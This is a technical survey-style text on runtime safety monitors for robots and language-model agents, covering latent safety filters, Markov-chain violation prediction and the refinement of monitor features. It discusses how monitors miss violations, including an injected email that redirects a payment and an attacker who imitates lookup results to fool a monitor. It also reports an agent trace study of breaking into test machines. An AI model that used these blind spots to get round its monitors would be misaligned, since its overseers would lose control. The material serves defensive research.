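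Better coordinates help when a rule concerns a quantity. Suppose an agent has $500 in its account and has placed orders for $450 that the shops haven't charged yet. The balance is as misleading as the car's distance from the obstacle. The useful feature is the balance minus the money already committed, which is $50. If every charge is known in advance, this feature works as a barrier function for the rule "never overdraw the account", because a shield can reject any order that would make it negative. No comparable formula exists for "don't mislead the customer", since that rule doesn't concern a quantity.

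A gateway could also run a check like the one in ModelPlex by comparing the company's records before and after each call. A $30 refund should lower the company's balance by $30 and leave other orders unchanged. If the tool counted in cents, the balance would fall by only 30 cents, and the gateway would detect the mistake. But nothing limits how far a faulty or hijacked tool can deviate from its description. It could empty the account in one call, before there is any result to compare. For most agents, then, this check can detect a wrong model but can't guarantee that it will prevent harm.

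### Learning the number from data

A neural network might learn the margin when nobody can write a formula for it. Robotics researchers do this with world models, which are networks that predict what a robot will observe after each action. An encoder compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent, and the world model predicts future latents. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced safety filters that run the reachability computation on the latent. A classifier trained on labeled examples identifies the failures, which can be hard to describe with equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

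These filters usually switch between the robot's own action and a fallback. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that the learned number doesn't work as a barrier function for gradual corrections. One reason is that training uses only data from the safety policy, so the number is inaccurate for the ordinary actions the filter has to judge.

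The encoder is an observation function, and it can discard information that the rule depends on. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. It succeeded in all 20 trials with both a heat camera and an ordinary camera, but failed 85% of the time with only the ordinary camera.

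Overall accuracy partly hid the problem. A simple classifier on the ordinary camera's latent labeled 87% of the test images correctly, but its accuracy was only 63% when safe and unsafe images were weighted equally.

Some failures are visible only once they happen. In another test, the robot tilted an opaque bottle filled with rice. The ordinary camera could detect a spill, but not whether the bottle was full. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the world model had predicted less than a 20% chance of one.

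### How much safety the encoder can hide

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove a bound on the damage. Let h(x) be the true safety of the real state x, and φ(z) the barrier function's value on its latent z. Many real states can share the latent z. The "fiber defect" D(z) is the largest amount by which the true safety of any of them falls below that of a chosen reference state. If φ never overstates the safety of the reference state, then

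h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z).

The defect measures how much less safe a real state can be than the indistinguishable reference state that stands for it. The filter needs a reserve as large as the defect. It needs a further reserve for the world model's prediction errors, because they can let φ itself drop below zero.

No reserve is enough for some encoders. Mootz and colleagues simulated a cart that balances a pole on a track, with an encoder that kept the pole's motion and discarded the cart's. Two runs produced identical latents throughout, yet the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds. No monitor that reads only the latent and the actions could have distinguished these runs. The world model's predictions gave no warning either, because the pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is.

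They then trained 60 encoders, half of them with the extra task of making the cart's position recoverable from the latent. The extra task lowered the median estimated defect from 0.803 to 0.032 but did not lower the prediction error, which averaged 1.29 with the task and 0.96 without it. A team that tests only how well its world model predicts could therefore choose the wrong encoder.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure the false alarms that a filter cannot avoid because of its encoder. They group similar latents and actions into cells and define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that gives one answer per cell must refuse at least this share of safe actions to stop every unsafe action in the data.

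Their test was a ball moving through a maze with a block in a random place. The block appeared only in the camera images. They compared three encoders, using trained classifiers that could also tell actions within a cell apart:

| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Collisions due to the block missed | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
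| World model's own, trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate, trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision, compared with 7% with the separate encoder. These results come from one maze and one world model, but they suggest that a representation built for predicting or planning may be a poor basis for a monitor.

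All three filters had the same statistical guarantee. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian set each threshold using unsafe actions held out from training, so that a new unsafe action would pass with a probability of at most 2%. The filters missed about 2% of unsafe actions overall. A filter that couldn't detect the block still met the guarantee because the guarantee is an average over all unsafe actions, most of which involved the walls.

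The guarantee also assumes that new unsafe actions resemble the held-back ones, which came from random movements, not from the planner that the filter later supervised.

### Safety filters for text and agents

Karnik and Bansal apply reachability to text generation in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025). They treat each new token, a word or part of a word, as a step. When a network estimates that the text is heading for harm, a filter slightly shifts the language model's internal numbers. The method detected offensive completions more accurately than two earlier control-based methods.

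The theory behind it makes three assumptions. It treats the model's internal representation of the latest token as the state, although the next token also depends on stored results from all the earlier ones. It assumes the model always picks the most likely token, whereas deployed models usually sample. It counts text as harmful only if a classifier trained on tweets rates it as more likely offensive than not, so a polite message that reveals a medical file would count as safe.

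Singh and colleagues use a barrier function instead and prove that a toxicity score stays a chosen distance below its limit. They state that the proof covers an idealized model, in which the text's representation changes continuously from layer to layer and the filter can adjust the first token's representation by any amount. Real models have discrete layers, round their numbers and sample their output. Singh and colleagues also show that if the score used in the proof differs from the intended score by at most η, the safety distance shrinks by at most η. This bound is useful when a smooth formula approximates a known classifier, but η is unknown when the classifier misses a whole kind of harm.

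*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to monitoring an agent, because it defines failure by what happens in the world instead of by the text. Its system, ReGuard, is a small language model trained by trial and error in a simulator to decide when to step in and what to do instead. In a shopping test, the margin is the user's $50 budget minus the total in the cart, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. ReGuard kept the total within budget for seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same model without the training. GPT-4o also kept seven within budget without special training, so the test provides little evidence about the method.

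Driving was harder. The agent received a written description of the road and had to choose when to steer:

| Who chose the steering | Reached the goal safely | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Filter with access to the exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |

Pandya and colleagues also tried a classifier that checked only whether the next action would cause a crash. This was in effect like monitoring the distance to an obstacle without subtracting the stopping distance. By the time the classifier raised the alarm, the crash was often unavoidable, so adding a good recovery policy hardly helped.

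ReGuard learns only an approximation of the reachability value, so it has no formal guarantee. It recognized just 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed to save the car. Even in the exact theory, each latent stands for a single real state, but the wax and cart examples show that this can be false.

Training also requires a simulator that reliably detects whether a run ended in harm, and the rule that defines harm has to stay fixed. A simulated shop can check for harm by adding up the cart. But for an agent that writes to customers, the simulator would have to judge whether a message was misleading, which is what the filter was supposed to learn.

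## Predicting violations from abstract states

ReGuard uses a neural network to estimate whether a run will end in failure, and nobody can check how the network reached its estimate. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) instead counts an agent's moves between a few abstract states and uses the counts to compute the probability that the agent will follow the rule, given its current state.

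In their example, a household robot cooking dinner may leave a lit stove unattended for at most ten minutes. If the user asks it to fetch a package from the porch, it can leave the kitchen and stay away for nine minutes without breaking this rule. A plain monitor reports nothing until the ten minutes are up, when the pot may already have boiled dry.

### From recorded runs to a probability

ProbGuard works in five steps:

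1. It evaluates a set of predicates, here "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". The answers form a row of bits, so 1, 0, 0 means that the stove is on and the robot is away but not yet late.
2. It counts how often each row of bits follows each other row in recorded runs. In the example, the stove goes on in 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, robot in the kitchen", which gives a probability of 16.85%.
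3. It smooths the counts by adding one to every transition that the designer considers possible. If that state had three possible successors, 31/184 would become 32/187, or 17.1%. A successor that never occurred in the recordings would get 1/187, about 0.5%, instead of zero. Transitions that the designer rules out, such as a crashed car reaching its destination, stay at zero.
4. It computes the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from the current one.
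5. It intervenes if that probability is below a threshold θ. It can stop the agent, alert a person or add a warning to the agent's prompt.

The first three steps produce a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them. The probabilistic shields described earlier need similar probabilities, but they also model the agent's choice of action, whereas this chain describes only what the agent usually does.

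The fourth step takes a little algebra. Suppose that a robot cooking in the kitchen next turns off the stove and finishes with probability 80%, and leaves with probability 20%. Once away, it returns in time with probability 90% and is late with probability 10%. Let k be the chance of never breaking the rule from the kitchen, and a the chance from outside it. Then

k = 0.8 + 0.2a and a = 0.9k,

which gives k ≈ 97.6% and a ≈ 87.8%. With θ = 0.9, the monitor does nothing while the robot cooks and warns it as soon as it walks out, ten minutes before the plain rule would react.

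The calculation needs a state in which the task is over. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses a chain without one, and in its model every agent eventually breaks the rules with probability 1. Real agents finish and stop, so *SafetyDrift* bases its warnings on the next few steps.

### What merged states can hide

A Markov chain assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. A language-model agent receives its whole transcript at every step, so there is little reason to expect a three-bit state to have this property. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that the latest turn of a conversation has the most influence on a model's next state, but that the turns two and three back also have non-negligible effects.

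The stove predicates don't record how long the robot has been away, so the chain assigns the same risk after one minute as after nine. In their driving experiments, Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing the chain with a countdown automaton, which adds the number of steps left to the state.

Merging states is harmless under a condition called lumpability. Suppose the full system is a Markov chain and a designer sorts its states into groups. The groups form a Markov chain too, whatever the starting state, if and only if all states in a group have the same total probability of moving into each group. For any groups A and B,

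P(x → B) = P(x′ → B) for all x and x′ in A.

*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) illustrates this with a textbook model of the weather in the Land of Oz. Rain and snow are each followed by a nice day a quarter of the time, so they can be merged into "bad weather". Rain and nice days can't be merged, because snow follows rain a quarter of the time but follows a nice day half the time. According to *Inference of higher order substitution dynamics by Markov chain lumping* (2008), the condition never holds exactly in practice, so merges must be judged by how closely they meet it.

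It can fail badly enough to make a warning useless. Suppose the robot is out of the kitchen with the stove on. If the user is free to take the package, the robot comes back late only 2% of the time. If the user is on a phone call, the robot has to handle the delivery alone and comes back late 40% of the time. The predicates don't include the call, which was going on during a quarter of the recorded trips. The chain therefore learns a risk of

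0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 40% = 11.5%.

| Situation | True chance of staying safe | Chain's estimate | Monitor with θ = 0.9 | Monitor with θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User free | 98% | 88.5% | needless warning | no warning |
| User on the phone | 60% | 88.5% | warning | no warning, though the risk is high |

No threshold can separate the two situations, because the chain assigns both the same probability. If the chain had a predicate for the call, any threshold between 60% and 98% would separate them. The stored estimate can also become outdated. If the family starts taking half its calls at dinner time, so that a call is going on during half the trips, the average risk rises to 21%, but the stored estimate stays at 11.5%.

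Yet the three original predicates are enough to check the rule itself, since judging whether the robot has been away too long doesn't require information about the phone. A view can therefore leave no indistinguishable pair and still be too coarse for prediction. The designer of a predictive monitor has to capture the causes of violations, which are much more numerous than the conditions that define them.

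### The same problem in recorded agent runs

Dhodapkar and Pishori ran into this with 357 recorded runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet. They sorted each moment of a run into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", according to the data the agent had accessed, the tools it had used and whether its actions could be undone. When they fitted one chain to all the runs, an agent at the "mild" level had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, but an agent at the "critical" level had only a 29.5% chance.

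The levels appeared in the wrong order because they did not distinguish between types of task. Mild states came disproportionately from research and communication tasks, all 100 of which ended in a violation, while critical states came from every type. With a separate chain for each type of task, higher levels again meant higher risk.

Their monitor, which uses the separate chains, caught 36 of 38 violating test runs (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps early, and flagged 4 of 34 safe ones (11.8%). The chains seem to add little to what can be predicted from the type of task alone. Across all 357 runs, flagging every communication and data-handling task before it starts would catch 180 of 186 violating runs (96.8%) and flag 20 of 171 safe ones (11.7%). The labels are also rough, because the software counted any email sent after the agent read sensitive data as a violation, without checking whether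 the email contained that data.

A designer can test whether adding earlier states to the current one improves predictions. Dhodapkar and Pishori predicted the next risk level correctly 75.3% of the time from the current level, 81.6% from the last two and 83.6% from the last three, and a statistical test rejected the Markov assumption that the next level depends only on the current one. But a monitor that used the last two levels caught the same share of violations, with the same rate of false alarms, as one that used only the current level, so the assumption can be false without much effect on the warnings.

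*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) makes such tests a condition for using a chain. Its software, TraceToChain, accepts a chain only if a second step of memory doesn't improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters, and if the chain reproduces how long successful runs take. The timing check alone isn't enough. On 15 simulated collections of runs with longer memory, it accepted every chain, while the memory check rejected every one. The evidence so far comes only from simulated runs. A chain can also pass both checks while a fact stays hidden. If the phone call leaves no mark on the earlier bits, looking further back at those bits won't reveal it.

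### Results in the household

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks from SafeAgentBench, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. They learned the chain for each task from 30 recorded runs. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt so that the agent could change its plan.

Without a monitor, the unsafe and completed runs add up to 100%. Stopping runs at random would lower both rates in proportion. As a baseline, the last column shows the unsafe rate that random stopping would leave at the same completion rate.

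| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed | Unsafe outcomes with random stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 33.5% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 28.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 13.9% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 7.1% |
| Warn in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 32.7% |

Stopping at the strictest threshold prevents 94% of the unsafe outcomes, but also more than four-fifths of the tasks that would have been completed. At θ = 0.3, stopping does only slightly better than stopping at random. Warnings work much better, preventing about 65% of the unsafe outcomes and keeping 80% of the completed tasks, because a robot that corrects the problem, for example by turning off the stove before leaving, can still finish its task.

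It isn't clear how much of this improvement depends on accurate predictions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, studied monitors in which a language model, instead of a chain, forecasts the consequences of each action and can block it. On a benchmark of digital office work, forecasts raised the safety score of an agent based on Qwen3.5-27B from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. When they replaced the forecasts with irrelevant text, the safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. Reversing the forecasts gave the highest safety score, 90.1, with a completion score of 13.7. These results suggest that interrupting an agent can make it look safer even when the reason given is irrelevant or wrong. Wang and colleagues report no comparable test, such as giving the robot the same warnings at random moments.

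### Results on the road

The driving tests used Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in a simulator. They show that the method works on another kind of system, but because Apollo contains no language model, they do not show that it predicts violations by language-model agents. Wang and colleagues chose seven scenarios that lead to violations and learned a chain for each from 30 runs. The table gives the average time between the alarm and the violation. They also measured false alarms on safe runs from six scenarios but did not state the number of runs.

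| Scenario and rule | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| 2. Stop for a red light | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| 3. Don't collide | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| 4. Stop for a red light | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| 5. Stop for a red light | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| 6. Don't collide | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
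| 7. Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| **False alarms on safe runs** | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that also raised an alarm on all the safe driving, so its alarms do not distinguish safe driving from unsafe driving. Only θ = 0.3 looks usable. At that setting, the monitor raised no false alarms and flagged every violation in advance, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The warning of 0.01 seconds is shorter than the check, which takes about 0.1 seconds.

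The yellow-light rule gives the car 10 seconds to stop, so an alarm 15.84 seconds before the violation came almost six seconds before that period began. The chain may have learned mainly that this scenario tends to end in a violation, which would help less at an unfamiliar junction.

Wang and colleagues also compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier system that raises an alarm when a measured quantity, such as a distance, gets too close to its limit. With REDriver at its most sensitive setting and ProbGuard at θ = 0.3, ProbGuard warned earlier in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. The comparison doesn't include REDriver's false alarms, so it doesn't show which system is better.

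### What the statistical guarantee covers

Thirty runs are few, and Wang and colleagues calculate how many a formal guarantee would need. Let p be the true probability that the agent stays safe, and p̂ the chain's estimate. The guarantee, known as "probably approximately correct", has the form

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

They use ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so the estimate has to be within ten percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. For the household tasks, this takes between 530 and about 100,000 runs, far more than the 30 runs in the experiments.

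The requirement varies so much because some chains magnify small errors. Suppose a car stays in the same abstract state 99.9% of the time, and otherwise crashes or arrives, each with probability 0.05%. Its chance of eventually crashing is 50%. Estimating those probabilities as 0.07% and 0.03% would be an error that is hard to notice, but it would raise the computed chance to 70%. The real driving chains are even more likely to stay in the same state, and their magnification factor is between ten million and a hundred million.

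That makes the full guarantee infeasible for driving. Wang and colleagues instead use a weaker one that drops the smoothing, covers only the violation being monitored and needs 185 to 1,016 runs. Its theorem bounds the probability of a violation from the start of a run, but a monitor needs the probability from the current state, which the recorded runs may have reached only a few times.

An error of ten points can also change which situation the chain ranks as riskier. In the third driving scenario, the chain puts the collision risk of a slow car at 47.15% with no priority vehicle ahead and at 56.78% with one. Wang and colleagues treat this difference as evidence that the scores are well calibrated. The order makes sense, but the figures are less than ten points apart, so even a chain that met the error bound could have reversed them. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists calibrated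 uncertainty for agent monitors as an open problem.

More data can't fix a bad abstraction. The guarantee assumes that the agent is a Markov chain over the chosen states, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover a choice of states that leaves something out. A million recorded trips would give a very precise estimate of the robot's risk, 11.5%, but that figure is wrong whether or not the user is on the phone.

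### The price of another predicate

The obvious remedy is to add the missing predicate, but each one can double the number of states. With n predicates there are up to 2ⁿ states and up to 4ⁿ transitions to estimate. Suppose a designer has 30 runs of 20 transitions each, 600 in total. The last column gives the time per check that Wang and colleagues measured for the household agent:

| Predicates | States, at most | Average observations per state | Time per check |
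|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 75 | 13 ms |
| 4 | 16 | 38 | 28 ms |
| 5 | 32 | 19 | under 50 ms |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.6 | not measured |

Some combinations are impossible, such as a speed that is both zero and above 50, and the designer can remove them. The remaining states may still have few recorded moves each. If the recordings contain a single move from a state with ten possible successors, smoothing gives the observed successor a probability of 2/11, or 18%, and each of the others 1/11, or 9%. If one of those others is a violation, the monitor reports a 9% risk of a move that never occurred in the recordings. Adding the phone call to the stove predicates would probably be worth it, but with every fact that might delay the robot included, most of the chain's probabilities would come from smoothing.

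Dhodapkar and Pishori measured how much data a small chain needs. With five risk levels, accuracy in predicting the next level rose from 65.6% with 35 runs to 72.3% with 178, then leveled off at around 74%. They estimate that a reliable five-state chain needs roughly 200 runs, and they expect a chain with their full set of 60 states to benefit from more runs.

The times in the table are short compared with a call to a language model, but they depend on results stored in advance. Without them, ProbGuard's probability calculation took 430 milliseconds on average.

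A designer can also predict violations without a chain. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) defines a predictive monitor as a program that estimates the probability of a given pattern within the next k steps, and obtains the estimate by sampling possible continuations. This avoids the Markov assumption, but the monitor has to draw samples at every decision, and for an agent that uses tools, those samples require simulated tool results. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, compared learning chains with sampling many runs, and found that learning might be less effective given the same amount of time. For a live monitor, the main advantage of a chain is that most of the computation is done before the agent starts.

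### Early warning or a plain rule

Prediction helps very little with the rule "no refund before approval". A shield can wait until the agent tries to issue the refund, when its verdict is certain, and blocking the refund then does no more harm than blocking it earlier. A predictive monitor might interrupt the agent while it is still looking up the order, even though most such runs go on to get the approval.

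Prediction is more useful when intervening at the last moment is too late, as with a moving car or an unattended stove. Even then, a plain rule with a safety margin is a strong alternative. "Return within eight minutes" needs no recorded runs and no Markov assumption, and it gives the robot two minutes to get back. It may call the robot back unnecessarily, but the designer knows exactly when it will do so. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues compared ProbGuard with AgentSpec, which enforces plain rules. They report that ProbGuard used 12.05% fewer tokens, but not how many violations AgentSpec would have prevented on the same tasks, so the comparison doesn't show whether prediction works better than plain rules.

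Longer forecasts are also harder to get right. When Zhao and colleagues tested language models as forecasters on recorded runs, several identified far fewer of the risky actions beyond the first step. Their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable because most actions are harmless, so predicting "no risk" is usually correct. ProbGuard's estimates may also stop applying after deployment, because it learns its chain from runs collected beforehand and doesn't update it. This could happen when the company switches to another model, or when an attacker steers the agent into behavior that the recordings don't contain.

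This is a reason to let predictions trigger only interventions that disrupt the task little. In the household tests, warnings reduced the number of completed tasks far less than stops did at the same threshold. The monitor could remind the robot about the stove when the chain's estimate falls below 90%, and switch the stove off remotely after eight minutes regardless of the estimate.

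## Choosing, testing and refining the features

The stove monitor got the robot's risk wrong because it had no predicate for the phone call. Designers can get predicates from experts, the wording of a rule, a language model that translates a request, or recorded runs. Any of these sources can leave out something important, so designers need to test the predicates and often repair them.

### Experts and the wording of the rule

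An expert on the household could have listed the phone call in advance. ProbGuard and ContrAgent both depend on domain experts to choose or review the predicates. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such lists take a lot of work and need updating whenever the agent or its tools change.

A formal rule already lists the features to record. They are its atoms, the smallest parts that can be true or false. The payee rule of Kekatos and colleagues has two, transfer(p) and known_payee(p). A view that records which atoms hold at each event, and for which account, is sufficient for checking the rule because nothing else affects whether the formula is true. The other sources of features don't guarantee this. Even with a formal rule, though, software has to work out from the trace whether known_payee(p) is true, and the atoms cover only what the rule's author thought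 of. The payee rule has no atom for the amount, so it can't catch an inflated invoice from a known supplier.

### Translating the user's request

Most requests come without a formal rule. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) uses language models to write one for each task, such as "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000."

1. One model turns the request into a goal in Prolog, a logic programming language. The goal contains the recipient, the amount, the threshold of 1000 and the label `balance_check`.
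2. A second model call splits the goal into tool calls with preconditions and postconditions. Checking the balance makes `balance_known(B)` true, and the transfer requires `balance_known(B)`. The model also lists risky text patterns, such as `rm -rf`, which need the user's consent.
3. Ordinary code checks each proposed call against the plan and the patterns. If the agent tries to transfer the money first, the code blocks the call and tells the agent to check the balance.

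The published plan requires the agent to have checked the balance before the transfer, but no step compares the balance with $1,000. The checker can't distinguish a run with $1,200 in the account from one with $200, although the user wanted a transfer only in the first. The only safeguard against a mistaken transfer is a request for confirmation. The Prolog interpreter can't catch such omissions because it checks only the syntax, and VIGIL's translator made a similar error when it dropped the word "bulk". Batole and colleagues acknowledge that the checker enforces the derived specification even where it differs from what the user wanted.

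The test used 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model imitates the tools. The share of runs with a safety failure fell from 77% to 39%, and the helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. The checker approved about half of the 1,081 proposed actions outright, sent 27.0% back for revision, added a user confirmation to 21.4% and rejected 0.9%. After a request for revision, the agent found an acceptable action within three attempts 68% of the time. When it didn't, the software could fail open by letting the last proposed call run anyway.

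Failures fell most on programming tasks, from 88% to 40%, because simple text patterns catch many destructive commands. The failure rate was still 47% on finance tasks and 48% on tasks with smart-home devices and robots. Batole and colleagues suspect that the translation misses intermediate conditions in these areas, such as proof that the user owns an account. The overall gain is hard to interpret because the software itself writes the user's confirmation into the record, so the test doesn't show how often a real user would have refused. The agent also received hints from a ready-made plan, which may explain part of the improvement in helpfulness.

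### Patterns learned from traces

Designers can find features in recorded runs even when nobody has written a rule. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent trying to break into 12 deliberately vulnerable Linux machines, with 20 runs on each. A language model proposed categories for the agent's actions and the machines' responses, merged near-duplicates, and assigned a pair of categories to every step. For example, the command `sudo -l` lists what a user may run as an administrator, and the model labeled the response `EXPLOITABLE_SUDO` if it revealed a way in.

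The Alergia algorithm then learned a Markov chain for each machine. It puts two histories in separate states if different events tend to follow them, so a state, unlike a row of ProbGuard's predicates, can retain some of the past. One chain showed that the agent used an exploitable permission immediately only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring.

To test how much the chains had captured, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used them to suggest commands to weaker models, one at a time. With this help, a model with 14 billion parameters took over the machine in 23 of 60 runs, compared with 1 of 60 without it. The categories therefore retain much of the information needed to break in, but they may omit information needed to enforce a rule. For example, if a company hires the agent to test only machine A, the same attack on machine B would get the same categories. Using the chains as runtime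 monitors is still future work.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) uses a simpler method without a language model. The method reduces each message to a symbol, such as the tool's name, and the automaton's state is the last symbol. The automaton allows a step from one symbol to the next if that step occurred in the recordings, except for some steps that occurred only once. On 12 public datasets, the resulting automata had 7 to 43 states and could follow, on average, at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs.

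An automaton of this kind can't check the refund rule. Suppose the recordings contain two sequences:

- look up, approve, message, refund
- look up, message

The automaton also accepts "look up, message, refund", in which nobody approved the refund. Its state is only the last symbol, so once it reaches "message", it no longer stores whether an approval came before. More recordings wouldn't change that. More generally, E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that examples of what a system does, without examples of what it doesn't do, are generally not enough to identify the rules that generate its behavior. Cho and colleagues claim only to recover which steps follow which. Their recordings also include failed runs, so a sequence that fits the automaton isn't necessarily one anybody wanted.

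TriCEGAR chooses its predicates automatically by how well they predict the agent's next tool. In the two banking runs, this criterion would never select the account history, even though that field determines whether the payment was allowed. Both agents call the same three tools in the same order, so no extra field can improve the prediction.

### Predicate abstraction and counterexample-guided refinement

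Engineers who verify programs have a systematic way to find missing predicates. They start with predicate abstraction, which merges all program states that give the same answers to a chosen set of predicates. One abstract state can step to another if at least one real state in the first can step to a real state in the second, which makes the abstraction an over-approximation. Counterexample-guided refinement then improves it in a loop:

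1. Check whether the abstract model can reach a violation. If it can't, the program is safe and the loop ends.
2. If it can, test whether the real program can carry out the same steps. If so, the engineer has found a real bug.
3. If the real program can't, the violation is spurious. Find a predicate that rules it out, add it, and return to step 1.

For example, the earlier abstraction merged approved and unapproved orders into "order ready". The abstract model contains a run in which a new order becomes ready and the agent refunds it. In the real software, a new order starts with approved = false and the refund function requires approved = true, so this violation is spurious.

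To find the missing predicate, the engineer describes the two halves of the run as formulas:

- A: approved = false and amount = 30
- B: approved = true and payment = amount

A and B can't both be true. A Craig interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B and uses only variables that appear in both. Here the interpolant is "approved = false". The amount also appears in both formulas, but it plays no part in the contradiction. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) explains that interpolants taken from a proof contain only the variables that mattered to the proof, which is why they make good predicates.

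Adding the predicate "approved" splits "order ready" in two. New orders enter the unapproved half, which has no step to a refund, so the next check finds no violation and proves the software safe. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (2025) proves for its class of systems that the added predicates always eliminate the spurious run they were derived from. Other spurious runs may remain, so the loop repeats. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) extends the same loop to systems with probabilities.

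Step 2 is the difficult one for agents, because there is no complete model to test the violation against. Koohestani and colleagues propose treating a violation as spurious if it contains a step that no recorded run supports. They point out that this gives no guarantee about runs outside the log, since a real attack may not have happened yet. They haven't implemented the refinement loop. They tried their prototype on a simple file-handling agent, where it raised many false alarms when it looked for unusual ratios of reads to writes. They suspect some of its states were too broad.

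### Refining a monitor with recorded runs

A designer can still borrow the loop's main idea and let wrong verdicts point to missing features. The procedure for a runtime monitor is:

1. Collect runs and label each with the correct verdict, using the full trace.
2. Group the runs by what the monitor receives, and look for groups that contain both verdicts. Any such group violates the sufficiency condition.
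3. List the fields, or relations between fields, that separate the two kinds of run.
4. Choose the cheapest one. The cost includes delay, memory and access to private data, as well as the risk that an attacker can fake the field.
5. Add it to the view, and retest on runs that played no part in the choice. Then return to step 2.

If all the runs in a group need the same verdict and the monitor still gets it wrong, the automaton needs fixing and a new field won't help. A view with too much detail can also let a poor monitor pass step 2. If the view includes the full text of every email, hardly any two runs look alike, so the designer finds no mixed groups.

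For the two banking runs, the view starts with call names only, which can't separate them. These are some of the features that the designer could try:

| Candidate feature | Separates the two runs? | What happens on held-out runs |
|---|---|---|
| The money goes to this attacker's account number | yes | Misses an attacker with another account |
| The email says "pay the March difference" | yes | Misses a reworded email |
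| The payee's number appears in an email | only if the supplier's invoice omits its number | Flags honest invoices that include a number |
| The payee's number appears in text that looks like a lookup result | yes | Misses an email that imitates a lookup result |
| The payee's number came back from a lookup the agent issued | yes | Handles all of these cases |

The first two features use the fewest resources, and they would pass a test on the original pair alone. The fourth fails only if the held-out runs include an attacker who knows how the monitor works, so the designer has to write such runs deliberately. The last feature uses more resources because the monitor has to store every account number that a lookup returns, but it uses the fewest of any feature that passes.

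A second round might turn up a supplier whose account number has spaces in the payment request but none in the bank's records. A plain text comparison would mark the supplier's account as unknown, as it would a thief's. Removing the spaces before comparing fixes this. It is another repair to the software that evaluates the rule's atoms, and the atoms themselves stay the same.

None of this works if the labels in step 1 are wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared human labels with a program that recomputed what each tool should have returned. Three annotators mostly agreed with each other, but their majority verdict differed from the program's on 18 of 85 runs. A check against the recomputed results supported the program in 16 of these cases and the annotators in none, with two unclear. The annotators had only a task description to compare each answer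 with. In eight of the disputed runs, the agent gave a plausible answer without ever calling a tool.

### Why the loop may never end

Refinement may never finish, even on a program. Suppose software allows a refund only while there have been fewer refunds than payments, and an engineer wants to prove that refunds never exceed payments. With the predicates "at least one payment" and "at least one refund", the abstract model allows one payment and two refunds. Adding "at least two" for each still leaves a spurious run with two payments and three refunds, and so on. Refinement would end at once if the method found the single predicate "refunds ≤ payments".

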